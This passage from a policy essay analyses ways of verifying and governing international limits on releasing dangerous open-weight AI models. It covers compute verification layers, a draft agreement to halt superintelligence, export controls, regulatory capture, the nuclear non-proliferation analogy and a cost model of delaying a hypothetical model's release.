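A sensible party that wants to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data center only 30% of the time, it will build the data center, and the agreement's overall chance of catching it is 30%. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks.

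| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of the work they do | A chip's supplier may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices on the links between chips compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total compute from signs such as power use, and a trusted cluster reruns part of the declared work | Small runs can hide in the margin of error |
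| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely and have a reason to | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several mediocre monitoring methods can together be much better than one at exposing a hidden data center, even if they are not fully independent. If three independent methods had a 30%, 40% and 50% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 79%. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, since a state that can silence its engineers can probably also coach them for interviews.

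The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run and open the log to audit. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%. A company with a million H100s that misreported 6% of its compute could hide 60,000 chips, enough to train Heron about 15 times in 90 days. That error might be tolerable in an agreement to slow AI research as a whole, which is Dean and Larsen's aim, but it is far too large for one meant to find every dangerous model.

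Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The methods cover Heron's original training, but not the programmer's four hours or the gang's attack. In four years, they might not cover the training of a model as capable as Heron either.

These methods could help more with verifying a promise to withhold a model. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in chips and network taps might confirm that weights stay encrypted and run only on approved chips. A government could then be fairly confident that a rival was keeping a dangerous model contained. If somebody published the weights anyway, the release would be public knowledge within hours, but nobody could undo it.

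### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They fear it could cause human extinction and want the halt to last for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, approves and monitors medium-sized ones, and finds the world's AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

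Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the draft's ban at 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden group would struggle to break it. But as training methods improve, the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model in the same time falls to a third each year, and after two years it would be fewer than two. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. They would monitor researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

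The draft deals with the publication of dangerous weights mainly by preventing anyone from training such a model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would be more invasive. With an open-weight model, they would have to control everyone who had a copy.

That makes the date of any agreement matter a great deal. When Scher and colleagues wrote, training the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b had already used about four and five times as much compute as the ban would allow. Today's open-weight models are much stronger, and people would still have their copies. If inspectors counted the Brazilian programmer's training run by itself, it would be about a hundredth of the size that needs approval. The agreement would do little about Heron, though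 it might prevent a stronger successor.

### Export controls after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. In June, the US government treated access to Anthropic's closed models as an export and could stop it because Anthropic ran the service. Nobody has that control over Heron. The remaining chokepoint is hardware, since people need chips to run the model or train a better one.

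The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened this control in November. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around American limits by renting chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

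Brazil is on the list, but the rule would hardly have slowed the programmer, who needed 16 chips for an afternoon and could have rented them from a data center already in the country or elsewhere. The gang needs even fewer chips. But export controls can make it harder for a rival state to run tens of thousands of copies of Heron at once, or for a foreign developer to train the model's successor.

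### The intrusion each measure requires

The table runs roughly from the least intrusive measure to the most intrusive.

| Measure | Who has to reveal something | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting published models | Nobody | Nothing |
| Registry | Developers of strong open-weight models | Release plans and test results |
| Reports of large training runs | Companies with thousands of chips | Compute figures that they usually keep secret |
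| Incident reports | Victims, hosts and investigators | Details of attacks and weaknesses |
| Inspection of large data centers | Their owners and customers | Possibly code, data and unreleased weights |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Everyone who rents many chips | Names and amounts of compute |
| Records of prompts | Everyone who uses a hosted model | What they asked and what it answered |
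| Monitoring of private machines | Anyone who might have a copy | Potentially everything on the machine |

The first four would give governments a good deal of information without watching ordinary users. Companies may object to reporting compute, but Anthropic has started to publish some of its figures voluntarily. Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal processes and data. If the leading developers can disclose this much to the public, they can probably disclose more to an authority in confidence.

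Inspecting data centers is harder to justify if the only goal is to enforce a limit on open releases, because inspectors might see closed models and customers' data unrelated to publication. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk by restricting inspections to large-scale compute and using technology that confirms a claim without revealing the underlying data. Such technology is not ready for use between rival states.

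Identity checks would be tolerable if they applied only to customers who rent thousands of chips, but a threshold low enough to catch the Brazilian programmer would also cover many researchers and small firms. Storing users' prompts would expose even more people, and the attackers with the most to hide would switch to private copies of a model.

The 16-chip limit in the draft agreement would also be a heavy burden for the people who value open weights most. A hospital that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about twenty large chips, so it would have to move them to a facility that the coalition monitors. It could keep using the model, but it could no longer keep its patients' files and the machines that process them on site.

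## Whether an international regime would itself concentrate power

A body that can delay the release of a dangerous model can also delay the release of a competitor's model. Critics of international control fear that it would recreate the problem open release is meant to solve. Their argument has three premises:

1. A body that can block releases decides who may hold the strongest models.
2. Established companies and powerful states will shape its decisions.
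3. The people and countries it shuts out will become more dependent on those that have the models.

### How far the premises hold

A company barred from publishing a model's weights still has them and can sell access to the model. Blocking an open-weight release therefore leaves the model closed, and the company decides who can use it. Konwinski calls this a "permissioned frontier" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the company's answers to customers who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but the decision was Anthropic's. The premise holds for everyone who wanted the weights, though only for models above the red line.

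The economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit, a pattern called regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, adds that capture need not involve corruption. An official with three weeks to judge a model will rely on the engineers who built it.

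Powerful states can also act without an international body, as the US government did in June when it cut off access to Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments may need to license dangerous models but calls the cutoff arbitrary, because officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold. An international body with published red lines would have to give better reasons for such a decision, although its strongest members could still pressure it.

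The order also made other governments think about their dependence on American models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a report that the UK government is assessing how losing access to American frontier models would affect the country. Britain faces that risk even without an international regime. Blocking the release of an open-weight model would add to the risk only if that model could have replaced the American ones.

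### Concentration without a regulator

The best reply to the critics is that AI markets have become concentrated without a licensing regime. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American businesses use through APIs in their live products. The article's author works for Reflection, which publishes open-weight models and has a commercial interest in winning some of those customers.

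Amodei attributes much of the concentration to the need for compute, which open weights do not remove. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that a large company can publish a model and then use outsiders' improvements in its own products.

Leaving the market alone does not prevent capture either. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that companies in a concentrated market have more at stake and therefore more reason to lobby. They often lobby against rules. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all signed the July letter, which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that one of the most common justifications for capture was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. A captured body might therefore approve dangerous models as easily as it might block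 harmless competitors.

This reply shows that having no regime is not neutral. But a regime could still make concentration worse by imposing costs that only large firms can bear, by letting the companies it tests influence the tests, or by permanently dividing states into those with frontier models and those without.

### Costs that only large firms can bear

Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, calls the kind of agency Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicts long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though he concedes that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

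If a full test costs $5 million, it would add 1% to the costs of a company that spent $500 million on training, but double the costs of a start-up that spent $5 million adapting a downloaded model. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance to be a small part of total costs, because only companies that can afford frontier training would face the rules. That is reasonable for models trained from scratch, but open weights also let small companies build on someone else's frontier model.

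Governments could pay for the tests, but they could not easily compensate a start-up for waiting. Open-weight models overtake each other within weeks, so a three-month delay could make a start-up's only product obsolete. A large developer would have other products to sell in the meantime.

### Capture of the tests

Suppose a closed-model company sells a model that scores 70 on a hacking test, and a competitor wants to publish the weights of one that scores 62. The competitor must keep its weights private if the red line is 60 but can publish them if it is 65. Experts from the first company can sincerely argue for 60 and experts from the second for 65, and either choice would earn somebody a lot of money.

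The body could reduce this problem by fixing the test and the red line before it knows any model's score, and by excluding people with a financial stake from the decision. The exclusion would rule out some of the best-informed experts, but the body could still hear their evidence in public.

### The nuclear bargain

The treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons is the best-known example of a lasting division between states. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, which first tested one in 1974, could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

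| | States with nuclear weapons | States without them |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Must not transfer them or help others get them | Must not make or receive them |
| Inspection | No duty under the treaty to accept it | Must accept inspection of all peaceful nuclear activities |
| Peaceful technology | Must help share it if they can | Have a right to it |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | Must also negotiate |
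| Changing the treaty | Each has a veto | Need a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon state |

The treaty has 191 parties, so most countries have accepted the bargain. But many countries without nuclear weapons think the five recognized nuclear powers have not kept their side of it. The review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A dispute between the United States and Iran was a major cause. Flatoff and Kimball also report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the five powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The five disagree about much else, but they share an interest in keeping their position.

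Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI. An international agency would set safety standards and share the benefits of AI, and countries that met the standards could buy advanced chips. Belfield admits that critics could say this divides countries unfairly, as they say of the nuclear treaty. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. China's absence would be a serious weakness in regulating open weights, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

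*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China's government would probably see an AI agreement that made today's ranking of countries permanent in much the same way.

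### Why the bargain does not fit weights

Inspectors monitoring model weights would have no material to count, because a country that has the weights can copy them as often as it likes, whereas each new bomb requires more uranium or plutonium. Chips are much more like uranium, because they are physical and few companies can make them. However, Belfield's case for controlling chips weakens if better training methods reduce the compute a frontier model needs, and Anthropic's December figures suggest that this is happening.

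The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can survive a breach because one more country building a bomb does not give the bomb to the others. The treaty also requires three months' notice to withdraw. A country that left an AI agreement could defeat its purpose within minutes by publishing a dangerous model's weights, which everyone could have the same day.

The nuclear bargain also depends on separating civilian power from weapons, which is difficult but possible. AI developers cannot yet separate the peaceful uses of a model's hacking skills from the dangerous ones.

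Models are also easy to copy, so a country can share a safe one and still have it. If countries without developers received each model once the danger had passed, the division between states over that model could be temporary. They would still be behind on newer models, and many would lack the chips to run them. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* estimates that even the European Union hosts only 5–6% of the world's AI compute, compared with about 75% in the United States.

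### Limiting the power to block

**Exempting less capable models** would remove most developers from the regime. Özcan and colleagues and CFG favor tiers in which stronger models need more evidence of safety. Amodei says Anthropic has supported exemptions based on revenue or training costs, but a start-up with no revenue can still publish a dangerous model, so capability is a better criterion. A capability exemption would still miss models just below the limit that users later improve. The limit should rise when defenses improve, rather than when stronger models appear, because the existence of a stronger model doesn't make a weaker one harmless.

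**Putting a time limit on every block** lets a developer publish its model when the limit expires, unless the body finds new reasons to hold it. The body then has to justify each extension, and a company cannot keep a competitor out just because the body fails to act. However, a dangerous model could become public because the members failed to agree in time. A renewable three-month limit seems reasonable for hacking risks. For biological risks, where a defense may take years to develop, so short a limit would mostly create paperwork and opportunities for mistakes.

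A block on a model's release is meant to give defenders time to prepare, so it could end once defenses are ready. For example, the body could allow publication when 90% of the affected hospitals had installed a repair. The release date would then be unpredictable, and slow defenders could delay everyone else. A software maker that also sells a closed model would have a reason to repair its products slowly. An outside group should therefore measure progress, and the time limit should still apply.

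### Sharing access and resources

**Access for vetted researchers and defenders** lets useful work start while a model's release is blocked. CFG suggests following the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which let approved researchers use sensitive data. It also suggests letting some researchers work with a model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. An independent panel should choose who gets access, since a developer or a government might favor its own side. Each additional user would increase the chance of a leak or misuse.

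**Public research computing** addresses the shortage of chips, which releasing model weights does not fix. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute, access to the best models and engineering support. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, and Konwinski accepts that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets. Its scientists could still study safety methods and designs that those laboratories overlook.

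Parts of such a commons already exist. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a national research resource in the United States and a European program that offers public supercomputers for AI training. But users don't govern either one, so control over compute passes from companies to officials. For poorer countries, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks and donors help pay for compute, with open eligibility rules and independent review.

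Public money could also support models that are safe to publish. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. But if a public laboratory trained a model that crossed a red line, the block would have to apply to it too, because an exemption would only replace a private monopoly with a public one.

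**Sharing benefits** gives countries without frontier developers a reason to accept limits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that many international agreements offer benefits in exchange for limits, and discusses a shared international laboratory that would train frontier models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack them.

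A benefit in the form of chips and a local copy of a model that has passed the tests would make a country more independent than cheap access to a closed model would, but the giver would spend more money and lose more influence.

### Appeals and votes

If a regime blocks a model's release, the company should be able to appeal to people who did not make that decision. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any American licensing regime for weights should include the constitutional protections for speech, whether or not weights count as speech. Those protections usually include clear standards, a prompt decision and court review.

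An international appeal panel would have to see the evidence that a model is dangerous, which might include working attacks, so an appeal would make that evidence less secret. The block on release should stay in force during the appeal, because a release is irreversible. A deadline of perhaps 30 days would prevent a slow appeal from prolonging the block indefinitely without a ruling.

Countries without frontier developers would also need votes. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that most of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI, even though its people live with the results. But if a council had two members with frontier developers and ten without, simple majority voting would let the ten block every model, so the two would probably never join.

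The council could instead require a majority in each group to extend a block. An extension would then need the votes of the United States, China and most of the other members, so neither group could do it alone. But either frontier state could end a block by voting against an extension, even if the other 11 members thought the model dangerous. This loss of safety may be worth accepting, because a frontier state that lost the vote could leave the agreement and allow the release anyway.

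### A nine-month hold

Suppose a company in India trains Curlew, an open-weight model that can find a serious flaw in the networks of 1,000 hospitals and banks. The only other model that can find it is a closed one from an American company. The international body can allow the release of Curlew's weights immediately, delay it for nine months, or block it permanently. During a block, vetted defenders may use Curlew, and the Indian company may sell access to it with filters.

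With vetted access, defenders repair 100 organizations a month. After publication they repair 200 a month, because everyone can help. If *n* organizations are still vulnerable on the day of publication, the last repair comes *n*/200 months later, and the total exposure is

½ × *n* × *n*/200 = *n*²/400 organization-months

One organization-month means that one organization is vulnerable for a month while attackers have their own copy of the model.

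To estimate the cost of market power, suppose customers buy 10 million tasks a month. They pay $6 per task while only the two companies sell the ability, and $3 once many hosts can run Curlew. Each month that Curlew's release is blocked then costs customers an extra $30 million.

| | Immediate release | Nine-month hold | Permanent block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations still vulnerable at publication | 1,000 | 100 | No publication |
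| Exposure, in organization-months | 2,500 | 25 | 0 |
| Extra cost to customers | None | $270 million | $360 million a year |
| Who can cut customers off | Nobody, if they run their own copy | Two companies and their governments, for nine months | Two companies and their governments, indefinitely |

The hold prevents 99% of the exposure and costs about $109,000 per organization-month of exposure avoided. This is worthwhile if a vulnerable hospital has a 5% chance each month of an attack that costs $5 million, which is an expected monthly loss of $250,000. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $50,000 and the hold costs more than it saves. A permanent block prevents only 25 more organization-months of exposure, and customers pay for it every year.

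Nine months may also be too long. The first month of the hold avoids 475 organization-months and the ninth avoids only 75, though each costs customers $30 million. If the hold expired every three months unless renewed, the council would have to weigh these benefits against the cost each time. The American company earns more while the hold lasts, so its staff should not help decide whether to renew it.

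These results assume that nobody else publishes an equally capable model. Given the 4-to-7-month lag AISI measured for hacking, a developer outside the regime could well match Curlew before the nine months ended. If one published such a model after five months, 500 organizations would still be vulnerable, and the exposure would be 625 organization-months under either the hold or the permanent block. The hold should therefore end early if an equally dangerous model becomes public.

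The example also assumes that every organization eventually makes the repair. If 50 hospitals never did, a nine-month hold would only postpone their exposure. Those hospitals would need money and technicians more than time.

The comparison changes much more when the risk is biological. A nine-month hold would probably end long before a countermeasure was ready, and the damage from one successful attack could far exceed what customers would save from lower prices. A much longer block would be easier to justify, but only if it applied to every developer that could publish a similar model.
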